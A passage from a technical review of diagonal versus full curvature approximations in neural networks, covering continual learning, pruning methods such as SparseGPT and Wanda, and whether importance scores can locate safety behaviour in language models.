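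Independence between layers would make the parts of E that connect different layers small, but E can still be large because it also contains every interaction inside each layer. In the example with 1,000 rectified inputs, ‖E‖ is about 159 and τ is 0.5, so the ratio ‖E‖/τ is about 318 even if the layers are perfectly independent. Two projections of the same gradient can never differ by more than the gradient's length, so the bound is useless whenever the ratio exceeds 1. The mask also fails in this example. All the diagonal entries are equal and none exceeds the cutoff, so the mask blocks nothing, although one direction has 319 times the curvature that the diagonal approximation assigns it.

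Sadhu and colleagues also write that their method doesn't depend on a Fisher projection. They say that a penalty on changes to the model's predictions protects other abilities in practice, and that the theoretical guarantee follows from changing only the chosen layers. They are right that the method never inverts the Fisher matrix, the use Kunstner and colleagues criticised most directly. The appendix describes the mask as optional, but the published algorithm includes it, and removing it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.573 to 0.449.

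The proof also needs the projection. It removes the quadratic term by assuming that the update lies entirely in zero-curvature directions within the chosen layers. Restricting the update to those layers is not enough to remove the term. MANSU's last step, which enlarges small updates so that they survive compression to 4 bits, can also move the weights out of the zero-curvature directions. The flaw affects the guarantee but not the measured scores. The authors say they will add a measurement of ‖E‖/τ to the final version of the paper, which would show how large the error is for this model.

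### Measurements in trained language models

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) do compare individual entries in a large language model. They wanted to find the weights that Llama3-8B relies on to infer what other people believe. To justify using a diagonal approximation, they drew 100 random weights from the matrices in each layer and computed the empirical Fisher entries for every pair. The diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the off-diagonal ones, which the paper concludes are negligible.

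The sample is poorly suited to finding interactions within rows. If all 100 weights come from one matrix with 4,096 rows, on average only about one of their 4,950 pairs shares a row. The weights that Wu and colleagues change probably share rows far more often than a random sample would, because the paper describes them as a low-rank pattern concentrated on particular output coordinates of the query and key matrices. However, the method changes at most about 0.005% of the weights in a matrix, so there are fewer weak interactions to add up.

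Interactions between layers are easier to measure all together. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, moved all of a model's weights slightly in a random direction and recorded how the gradient changed. They then moved only one layer's weights, by the same amounts as before. If layers didn't interact, that layer's gradient would change identically both times. In Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the difference between the two changes was 94% as long as the first change. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

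These numbers are less bad for the block-diagonal approximation than they look. One layer contains only about 1/28 of a random direction's squared length, so if the blocks between layers were as large as the blocks within them, the difference would be about 98% and the similarity 0.19. The measured values suggest that a typical block between two layers has roughly a third of the squared size of a block within one. But for each layer, the approximation keeps one block and drops 27, which are larger in total than the one it keeps. A tool that changes only one layer avoids these interactions as long as the other layers stay fixed.

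The same test on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, after fine-tuning, gave a difference of 121% and a similarity of almost exactly zero. Numerical noise is a likelier explanation than the strong coupling between layers that Granziol and Juarev infer. In a random direction, a layer's own contribution and the contribution from the other layers are unrelated on average, so exact measurements should rarely give a difference above 100%. The differences also had an average length of only 0.0044, which is below the typical error of about 0.01 that the paper gives for 16-bit arithmetic.

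The Qwen result may not contradict Zhang, who saw the blocks between layers fade during training, because both the networks and the methods were very different. A large area of faint entries looks empty in Zhang's plots, which show each entry separately, but the Qwen measurement along random directions adds those entries up.

*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov, 2026) estimates off-diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including entries that connect different layers. It approximates the matrix by a sum of Kronecker products, the kind K-FAC uses within a layer, and then inserts the exact diagonal. On a network small enough to compute the true Hessian, the approximation with 16 products accounted for 42% of the total squared size of the Hessian's entries. With one product it accounted for 18%, and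 15 of those 18 percentage points came from inserting the diagonal. The estimates for the language models therefore show only roughly where weights interact.

In those maps, the strongest links between attention and feed-forward layers usually involved the value projection, the matrix that produces the vectors that attention passes between tokens. To check this, Yusupov and colleagues reduced pairs of layer types to 4-bit precision. They measured how much perplexity rose when both types were reduced together, then subtracted the increases from reducing each alone. Among pairs that joined attention to feed-forward layers, the largest remainders also involved the value projection. The researchers take this as confirmation that the interaction is real.

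However, subtracting perplexities can show an interaction even when the loss has none, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss and changes that add in the loss multiply in perplexity. Suppose two changes each raise perplexity from 10 to 20 and do not interact in the loss. Together they raise it to 40, an increase of 30, while the separate increases add up to 20. The remaining 10 comes entirely from measuring perplexity instead of loss. This remainder is largest for the most damaging layers, and the value projection was the most damaging in most of the tests. Subtracting losses instead would remove the problem.

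The maps also failed to predict the notable harm from compressing the attention output matrix together with a feed-forward matrix, where the estimated curvature was low. The authors suspect that compression disturbs a few unusually large coordinates of the residual stream. If so, the error comes from the size of the changes and not from a missing cross term.

### What a diagonal costs in continual learning

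Continual learning trains a network on one task after another, and the danger is that learning a new task destroys the ability to do the old ones. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher entry on that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps weights that were important for the old task close to their old values and leaves the others free to move.

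In the example with 1,000 rectified inputs, setting λ = 1 makes the penalty 319 times too weak in the steepest direction and about 1.5 times too strong in the other 999. No single value of λ corrects both errors, because raising it enough to fix the steepest direction makes the penalty about 470 times too strong in the others, which leaves little freedom to learn the new task.

In 2018, Ritter, Botev and Barber tested a penalty that includes interactions between weights, using K-FAC in place of the diagonal. They trained a small network on 50 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Accuracy across the tasks stayed above 90%, substantially better than with elastic weight consolidation and similar methods. Unlike the diagonal, K-FAC generally introduces a small error into each weight's own curvature, so its advantage here probably came from the interactions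 it keeps. Shuffled digits are an artificial test, and the result doesn't show how large the advantage would be for a language model.

### When a diagonal is good enough

Adam is the most familiar success of a diagonal approximation. It gives each weight its own step size and is used to train most large language models. Zhang found that on artificial quadratic losses, Adam's diagonal scaling helped less the further the Hessian was from diagonal. Zhang attributes Adam's advantage on transformers to the combination of near-separate blocks in the Hessian and large differences in curvature between them. A follow-up optimizer, Adam-mini, exploits this block structure to use far fewer step sizes, which halves Adam's memory use with about the same performance. Much of the benefit of Adam's diagonal scaling therefore seems to come from giving different blocks different scales, which doesn't require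 the weights inside a block to be independent.

The broadest evidence outside training comes from Li and colleagues, who found that Adam's stored squared gradients work about as well as the Fisher diagonal. The substitute is crude. Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, so opposing gradients cancel, whereas the usual Fisher diagonal squares each example's gradient first. Adam's running average also covers about 1,000 steps at its usual setting, so it includes gradients from older versions of the weights.

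The paper built on existing implementations of methods that use the diagonal and changed only the source of the diagonal's values, so the similar results suggest that the exact values often matter little.

The tests could not have revealed an error due to interactions between weights, because both versions ignore them. In the model merging application, for example, Fisher merging combines the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two models by calculating (F₁ + F₂)⁻¹(F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their Fisher matrices. When only the diagonals of these matrices are used, the formula takes a separate weighted average for each weight.

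Suppose the first model has the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and weights (1, 1), and the second has the loss ½(w₁ − w₂ − 2)² and weights (1, −1). Each fits its own task perfectly. Merging them with the full curvature matrices as F₁ and F₂ gives the weights (2, 0), which fit both tasks perfectly. All the diagonal entries are 1, so merging with only the diagonals gives the plain average, (1, 0), with a loss of 0.5 on each task. Any substitute for the diagonals that also gives the four entries equal values produces the same average and loss. Comparing the two diagonal versions would therefore not show whether either was close to the best merge. Detecting the error would require a third version that keeps interactions, such as K-FAC, run on the same models.

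## Pruning: when single-weight scores pick the wrong weights

Pruning is a good case for studying the harm done by ignoring interactions between weights, because researchers have tested scores that include interactions and scores that ignore them on the same networks.

### From magnitude to Wanda

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, |wᵢ|. Ranking weights this way is correct if they don't interact and the loss has the same curvature with respect to each one.

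Optimal Brain Damage scores each weight by ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², which accounts for the weight's own curvature but still ignores interactions between weights. Le Cun and colleagues checked how well the sum of these scores predicted the damage to their digit-reading network. The prediction was good until they had deleted about 800 weights (30%), after which the actual error rose above it. They attributed the gap to the cross terms, which grow with the number of deleted weights, and to the terms beyond second order, which grow as larger weights are deleted. They didn't measure the two effects separately. The ranking remained useful past that point, and with retraining, the network performed almost as well as before after losing 1,500 weights (60%).

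Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the full matrix and ranks weights by their readjusted cost, wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ). It also makes the adjustment. When it deletes weight i, it changes the whole set of weights by

−(wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column i of H⁻¹)

This sets weight i to zero and moves the others to their best values under the quadratic formula. The method then computes a new inverse and picks the next weight.

Deleting weights one at a time is essential because these scores aren't additive either. Take the earlier pair of weights with curvatures of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, and give each weight a value of 1. Each scores 0.095. Deleting the first moves the second to 1.9, and deleting the second then raises the loss by ½ × 1.9² = 1.805. The total increase is 1.9, exactly the increase from removing both together. The two initial scores add up to 0.19, a tenth of that. The Optimal Brain Damage scores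 add up to 1, which is also too low but much closer. So a score that accounts for interactions can be more misleading than a diagonal one if people sort by it and delete many weights at once.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the approach workable for large language models by pruning each layer to preserve that layer's output rather than the model's loss. If W is the weight matrix and X holds the layer's inputs on some sample text, the error to minimize is the squared difference between WX and the pruned layer's output. As in the linear layer described earlier, rows don't interact and all share one curvature matrix, here XXᵀ. The error is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact within a row. However, the method now treats layers as independent, so an output error that later layers would amplify counts the same as one that would not affect them.

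SparseGPT also takes two shortcuts within the layer. Once different rows have lost different weights, each row needs its own inverse matrix, and computing them all would take far too long. The method therefore moves through the columns from left to right and adjusts only weights to the right of a deleted one, so that all rows can share one sequence of inverses. It also chooses the weights to delete for 128 columns at a time, before making any adjustments in that block, so the choice doesn't reflect how deleting one weight in the block changes the scores of the others.

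With these shortcuts, Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in under 4.5 hours. Perplexity barely rose even when they removed 60% of the weights. Magnitude pruning preserved the same model's accuracy only when it removed up to 10% of the weights, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, then took the interactions back out. Their score, Wanda, is

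|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of that input over the sample text. SparseGPT's score is Wᵢⱼ² divided by the j-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the damping. If λ is zero and XXᵀ has no off-diagonal entries, that diagonal entry is 1/‖Xⱼ‖², and the score becomes the square of Wanda's. Wanda is thus Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer's output. It treats all weights as independent and leaves the remaining ones unchanged, and its scores can take 300 times less time to compute than SparseGPT's.

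### The first experiments

Hassibi and Stork compared the older three scores on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They trained a network of nine weights until it made no errors, and each method chose a different weight to delete. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its choice and adjusted the other weights, the network still made no errors. The networks pruned by magnitude and by Optimal Brain Damage could not relearn XOR, even with more training. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose correctly, while the two simpler methods did so only sometimes.

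They attribute this to the Hessian, which was "strongly non-diagonal" in every problem they had tried, with many off-diagonal entries about as large as the diagonal ones. But a network with nine weights also has almost no redundancy, so removing one wrong weight can break it, while a model with billions of weights can still work after many such mistakes.

Their larger tests were the MONK's problems, three small benchmarks in which a network has to learn a logical rule. Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the accuracy of earlier networks with far fewer weights:

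| Problem | Weights in the earlier network | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

These numbers measure how many weights the networks could do without, but not how much accounting for interactions between weights helped. The earlier networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, not pruned with a diagonal score. A follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, compared the method with Optimal Brain Damage, which uses a diagonal score, and Optimal Brain Surgeon did better on noisy classification problems. Part of that advantage may come from needing no retraining, since the paper suggests that the retraining in Optimal Brain Damage can make a network fit noise again.

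### Wanda against SparseGPT

In large language models at moderate sparsity (the share of weights deleted), accounting for interactions between weights has almost no advantage over a single-weight score that includes input size. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on seven tasks without retraining. Average accuracy was 63.5% before pruning. It fell to 53.7% with magnitude pruning, which scores weights by their size alone, to 61.1% with Wanda, which also uses the size of each input, and to 61.0% with SparseGPT, which also accounts for interactions. Including input size therefore recovered most of the accuracy that magnitude pruning lost.

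SparseGPT does better on average when there are limits on which weights can be deleted. Some chips run faster if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Pruning to this pattern also removes half the weights, but it often forces a method to delete important ones. Under this rule, SparseGPT averaged 56.4% and Wanda 55.8%. SparseGPT led by about two points on the two smallest models, but Wanda was slightly ahead on the three largest.

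Interactions could still matter despite these near-ties, because the two methods also differ in how they distribute the removed weights. Wanda removes the same share of weights from every row of a matrix. Sun and colleagues found that this improves pruning of language models even with plain magnitude scores, so it may offset some of what Wanda loses by ignoring interactions.

The results differ under heavier pruning. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that remove whole attention heads and groups of feed-forward neurons. Removing these units does far more damage than removing the same share of single weights. Wanda-sp adapts Wanda to such units, and SlimGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after pruning; it was 6.4 before.

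| Method | What it scores units by | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | Weight sizes | 20.5 | 324.5 | 27,000 |
| Wanda-sp | Weight sizes and input norms | 20.0 | 61.2 | 1,000 |
| SlimGPT | The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula | 19.2 | 196.8 | 26,000 |
| LLM-Pruner | Gradients | 13.2 | 26.6 | 103.3 |
| CoCurve | Effects on predictions, with interactions | 12.9 | 21.6 | 59.1 |

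At 30%, removing units at random gave a perplexity of 52.9, better than magnitude, Wanda-sp or SlimGPT. SlimGPT's poor result is not a fair test of interactions, though. Its Optimal Brain Surgeon score estimates the damage after the remaining weights are adjusted, but Gong and colleagues allowed no method to adjust them, so that they could compare only the choice of units. LLM-Pruner's much better result also suggests that most of the differences in the table come from how well each method scores single units.

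In another test, Gong and colleagues isolated the effect of interactions by running their method with and without its interaction terms. They held fixed how much they removed from attention layers and how much from feed-forward layers. Including interactions lowered perplexity by 0.4 when they removed 20% of the model and by 8.2 when they removed 30%. Average accuracy rose by about one point in both cases.

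### Why ignoring interactions often costs little

In the layer with 1,000 rectified inputs described earlier, a diagonal score works well even though almost all the curvature lies off the diagonal. The Optimal Brain Damage score for a weight in this layer is 0.25w². The Optimal Brain Surgeon score is about 0.17w², because the other weights can make up for part of the loss. The two scores give different estimates of the damage, but they put the weights in exactly the same order, and only the order matters for choosing which weights to prune.

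The predicted total can be right too, if the deleted weights have random signs, because their cross terms then cancel on average. But if 500 deleted weights all had the same size and sign, the damage would be about 160 times the sum of their diagonal scores.

Moderate pruning also removes little of a row's total squared weight. If the weights in the row follow a bell curve and their inputs are equally strong, the smallest half hold only 7% of it and the smallest 70% hold 22%. Going from 50% to 70% sparsity therefore triples the damage predicted by the diagonal scores and nearly doubles the number of pairs of pruned weights that can interact.

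Interactions between weights can still matter a lot for repairing a layer, even when they hardly affect the choice of which weights to delete. In the same example, with random signs, adjusting the remaining weights reduces the layer's error by about a third, although the method deletes exactly the same weights.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why light pruning does little harm to image classifiers. Light pruning mostly removed responses to complicated combinations of image patches, and the effects of these responses largely offset each other. Accuracy dropped once pruning began to remove responses to simple combinations.

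### Direct measurements of interactions

Two 2026 studies measured the effect of removing several parts of a language model together. Their results can't be applied directly to single weights because the parts removed were whole layers or modules.

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) splits four models into groups of two neighbouring layers and removes every possible set of up to six groups (up to four in the largest model), giving about 53,000 pruned models. For each set, it compares the joint increase in loss with the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. The interaction share is the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average size of the joint increase. It would be zero if the effects added up.

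| Model | Interaction share, 2 groups removed | Interaction share, most groups removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (6 groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (6 groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (6 groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (4 groups) |

The share combines two opposite effects. Each model has three to five critical groups, usually including the first ones, and removing any one of them more than doubles perplexity. Removing two of them does much less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because the model has already failed after losing one and the loss can't rise much further. This negative interaction comes from the size of the change. For the other groups, removing two does more damage than the sum. The extra damage is largest for neighbours and fades over roughly three to six layers.

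Nearby layers may substitute for each other, as the two redundant weights do. Su and colleagues found some support for this. In two of the four models, groups that made similar changes to the residual stream interacted more strongly than other groups the same distance apart. The link was weak in the third model and absent in the fourth.

Scoring each group separately ignores the interactions between groups. Removing the four lowest-scoring groups gave a perplexity 33% higher than removing the best possible four in Qwen3-1.7B, and 581% higher in Gemma. The lowest-scoring groups tend to be next to each other, and interactions between neighboring groups add the most damage.

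Adding only the pairwise interactions was far worse, selecting sets whose perplexity was 189 to 226,000 times that of the best set. To see how this can happen, suppose that removing any one of four critical groups raises the loss by 8, and removing any two raises it by 9. Each pair then has an interaction of −7. For all four groups, the separate effects add up to 32 and the six pairwise interactions to −42, so the formula predicts that removing all four will lower the loss by 10. Even correct pairwise terms don't help when the changes are so large that higher-order effects dominate. A greedy search that tested an actual pruned model at every step did much better, finding the best set in 13 of 20 cases.

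Letting the model adjust to the removal of layers reduced the interactions, as it does for single weights. Su and colleagues replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map fitted to imitate it. For the largest sets, this cut the interaction share from 62% to 36% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 57% to 28% in Llama. (The starting values are higher than in the table, probably because they leave out the critical groups.) The repair also changed which sets were best to remove. The best sets of four or more groups were always split into separate runs before the repair was added, but became a single block or a block and one short run.

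Gong and colleagues worked with 768 smaller units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed the units one at a time and recorded how the model's logits changed. If two units shift the logits in similar ways, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and if they shift them in opposite ways, the effects should partly cancel. The 768 tests therefore give an estimate of the joint effect for all 294,528 pairs.

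The estimate assumes that the two units' effects on the logits are additive. Su and colleagues tested this on their layer groups and found that the joint change differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%. The error may be smaller for single heads and groups of neurons, but the matrix in *CoCurve* probably misses part of the interaction.

Gong and colleagues then looked for units that seem safe to remove when scored separately but are not. They defined "bridge" units as those in the lowest 40% by separate score but the highest 40% by total strength of interaction with other units. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 87 of them. In five models, they removed either the bridge units or an equal number of weakly interacting units, matched one by one on score, type and number of parameters. In both cases, they then removed more units by the same rule until the same amount of the model was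 gone.

The researchers tested each model on four groups of abilities: common sense, science questions, reading comprehension and knowledge. Removing the bridge units gave worse results than removing the matched units in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by up to 23.7 percentage points. In Mistral-Small-24B, results in all four groups fell by at least 14.8 points more. This is the best evidence here that sets of units with equal individual scores can have very different joint effects, because the researchers removed the units instead of relying on estimated interactions. The result also held in two models when they matched units by layer.

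### What an average can hide

A pruned model can do well on the measure used to choose its weights and still lose a particular ability. Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and applied their linear repair. When they chose which layers to remove by minimizing perplexity, the pruned model had a perplexity of 22.6, but its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on five other tasks fell less, from 72.4% to 55.4%. Removing a different set of layers gave a worse perplexity, 39.4, but an MMLU score of 67.1%.

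The first model still gave most of its probability to the four answer letters, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The layers that MMLU depended on had little effect on perplexity. When Su and colleagues chose layers using a few MMLU questions instead, the score was 67.6%.

The same thing can happen with a narrower measure. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prune a small mathematical model while preserving its BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference. The agent removed 12.5% to 15% of the feed-forward neurons with almost no loss of BLEU, but the model solved fewer equations correctly after the largest cut.

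*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines what pruning does inside a model. They used GPT-2 small because earlier researchers had traced how it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The answer, Mary, comes from a circuit of 26 attention heads, including "Name Mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 12 pruned versions without retraining, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random.

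| Version | Prefers the right name | Perplexity on simple stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 42.2% | 18,934 |

Removing half the heads by magnitude deleted the heads that write the answer, and the model then chose between the two names at close to chance. Removing 30% of the neurons left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name more than four times out of five. One Name Mover head now put 65% of its attention on John and only 5% on Mary. The heads still copied a name, but the signals that determine which name they copy had changed, so checking only that the heads had survived would not have revealed the problem.

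This model had lower perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random, although it did much worse on the task. But its perplexity had still risen more than sixfold, a clear sign of damage. The study shows that perplexity can rank damaged models in the wrong order, but the MMLU result is better evidence that a respectable average can hide a lost ability.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, but they describe their method as removing the smallest. The reversal depends on an interaction in the broad sense, since removing the neurons changed the effect of the heads. However, they did not compare the effect of removing components together with the sum of the effects of removing them separately, and magnitude may be a poor score even for a single neuron. They also studied only one small model, with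 no safety training, so the results are at most a warning for researchers who use pruning scores to locate safety behaviour.

In the second task, GPT-2 had to give a year later than a given one, which it does mostly in its feed-forward layers. Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%. Which parts a model can lose depends on the task, so one list of importance scores can't rank them correctly for every task.

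## Importance scores as evidence of where a behaviour is stored

Pruning uses importance scores to decide which weights to remove from a model. Researchers also use such scores to infer which weights store a behaviour or a fact, such as refusing harmful requests or a person's phone number. If these inferences are correct, a developer could freeze the 1% of weights that produce refusals before anyone fine-tunes the model, or erase the phone number by changing only the weights that store it.

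The argument usually makes three claims: a weight has a high score, changing the weight changes the behaviour, and the weight stores the behaviour. "Stores" can mean either that training wrote the behaviour into that weight or that the behaviour is hard to bring back once the weight has been changed.

### Why a high score does not locate a behaviour

A weight can have a high importance score because it passes on information stored in another weight, so a high score doesn't by itself show where a behaviour is stored. It would if weights didn't interact, because the loss would then be a sum of separate functions, one for each weight, and each weight's contribution wouldn't depend on the others.

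Suppose a network computes u = w₂w₁x. The weight w₂ already equals 1, because the network uses it to pass on many other signals, and training on a new fact moves only w₁, from 0 to 1. A common first-order score is the weight times the slope of the loss along it. For w₁ this is

w₁ × ∂L/∂w₁ = w₁ × (dL/du × w₂x) = u × dL/du

and the same calculation for w₂ gives the same result. The two scores are equal for any loss and any data. They are also right about the effect, since deleting either weight sets the output to zero. But only w₁ learned the fact.

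The same thing happens in larger networks. For any ReLU unit, the first-order scores of the incoming weights, including the bias, have the same sum as those of the outgoing weights. The score therefore spreads along the whole path that carries a signal, including parts already in place before the model learned the fact. Scoring the weights on unrelated data can identify some of these earlier parts, such as w₂, which would score high there too.

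Weights that store a behaviour can also score zero, so a search for high scores can miss them. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂ but can't exceed 1, and both weights equal 1. A small change to either weight has no effect, so scores based on slope or curvature are zero for both. Deleting one weight leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0.

### Ten datasets, ten safety regions

If a model has a fixed set of safety weights, a method for locating them should find the same set whichever collection of harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods. The first ranks individual weights by one of two scores: SNIP, the absolute value of the first-order score above, or Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies a weight's absolute value by the norm of its input. Of the other three,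 SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of weight matrices, NLSR selects entries of a fine-tuning adapter, and SafeLayer selects whole layers.

For each method, the researchers took the dataset from the original paper and drew nine more of the same size. These came from another part of the same collection for NLSR, and from a different collection for the other methods. The single-weight scores used 128 requests per dataset, each paired with a refusal. Each dataset yielded one set of selected weights, and the researchers divided the number of weights in all ten sets by the number in at least one. They repeated the calculation after excluding "utility" weights, which score high on ordinary instructions. The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

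| Method | Overlap of the ten sets | Overlap without utility weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset. That seems right, but the figures look worse than they are, because overlap across ten sets is a much stricter measure than overlap between two. If each set has 100 weights, with 80 in all ten sets and 20 in no other, the ten-way overlap is 80/(80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29, although any two of the sets have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. SNIP's ten-way overlap on Llama-2-7B was also 0.29 when it selected the top 1% of weights. The share of each SNIP set that is common to all ten could be lower than 80%, but it can't be below 31%.

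Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would on average have a fraction of 10⁻²⁰ of the weights in common, which in a model with 7 billion weights almost certainly means none. The overlap therefore shows that the scores reflect something all ten datasets share.

Part of Wanda's higher overlap has little to do with safety, because its scores include the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million Wanda scores, but only the 4,096 input norms depend on the data. Any text that produces similar relative norms will select nearly the same weights. SNIP also includes the weight's size, but multiplies it by a slope that can differ for every weight. Wanda's greater stability is therefore not evidence that it is better at finding safety weights.

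The drop in overlap after excluding utility weights supports the same conclusion. Removing shared and unshared weights in equal proportion would leave the overlap unchanged. On Llama-2-7B, excluding the top 2% of utility weights lowered SNIP's overlap from 0.29 to 0.18, so the weights common to all ten sets must include a disproportionate number that the model also uses for ordinary requests. In the example with 100 weights, excluding 40 of the 80 shared ones lowers the ten-way overlap from 0.29 to 0.17.

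NLSR's low figures may have another cause. Its adapter consists of two small matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to the model's weights. Multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the individual entries of A and B depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two adapters could change a model in exactly the same way even if their largest entries were all in different positions. This might partly explain why the overlap on Mistral-7B is only 0.01.

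### Does instability come from interactions?

Interactions between weights can make a selection unstable. If several weights are nearly interchangeable, they may have nearly equal scores, and small differences between datasets will determine which of them pass the cutoff. Li and colleagues mention the related possibility that other neurons take over when someone freezes a safety region.

But their results fit the simpler explanation that the scores depend on the data. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, they added the datasets one at a time and tracked the overlap without utility weights. Adding the last dataset reduced the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it was the original dataset, which came from elsewhere.

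They also built datasets that each covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar requests led to more similar sets of weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only five topics, which give only ten pairs, and some are not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with 12 topics, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

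A model whose weights don't interact could produce the same pattern if it used different weights to refuse requests about drugs and about cybercrime. Interacting weights can also have stable scores. The two copies above, for example, score zero on every dataset as long as the output stays at its limit. Unstable scores are a good reason to distrust a map of safety weights, but finding out whether interactions cause the instability requires measuring joint effects, which this study did not do.

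### Layers may be easier to find than weights

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a safety rating of the model's answers would change with each weight, then multiplies that slope by a standard deviation meant to represent how far the weight typically moves. In ordinary (dense) models, the highest scores are mainly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of attention. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, the highest scores are mainly in the feed-forward blocks of late layers.

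The paper calls a weight safety-critical if changing it has a large effect on safety. Its claim about location is therefore about the effects of changing weights, not about where training stored the behaviour. The score is also first-order and treats each weight separately.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues replaced the model that rates the answers. The weights selected with either rater had similar effects on safety, differing by less than one percentage point in five of seven models and by at most 2.7 points in the other two. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the rater, but the selected weights may still differ, because different sets can have equal effects. The test also differs from that of Li and colleagues, who varied the requests rather than the rater.

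The two papers may both be right, at different scales. Li and colleagues confirmed the first step of SafeLayer, which looks for the layers where a model starts to represent harmful and ordinary requests differently, and found a similar pattern for all ten datasets. They could not reproduce the next step, which is supposed to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers, and the boundaries changed with the dataset. Claiming that the datasets roughly agree on the layers is much weaker than claiming to know which weights to freeze. Two earlier papers reported that freezing preserves safety during later fine-tuning, and one found that it does not.

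### A test with known locations

We can check whether a method found the right weights only if we know where the knowledge is stored. Comparing the method with another importance score would only show whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the location before training.

The researchers continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorize the data well enough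 to be useful.

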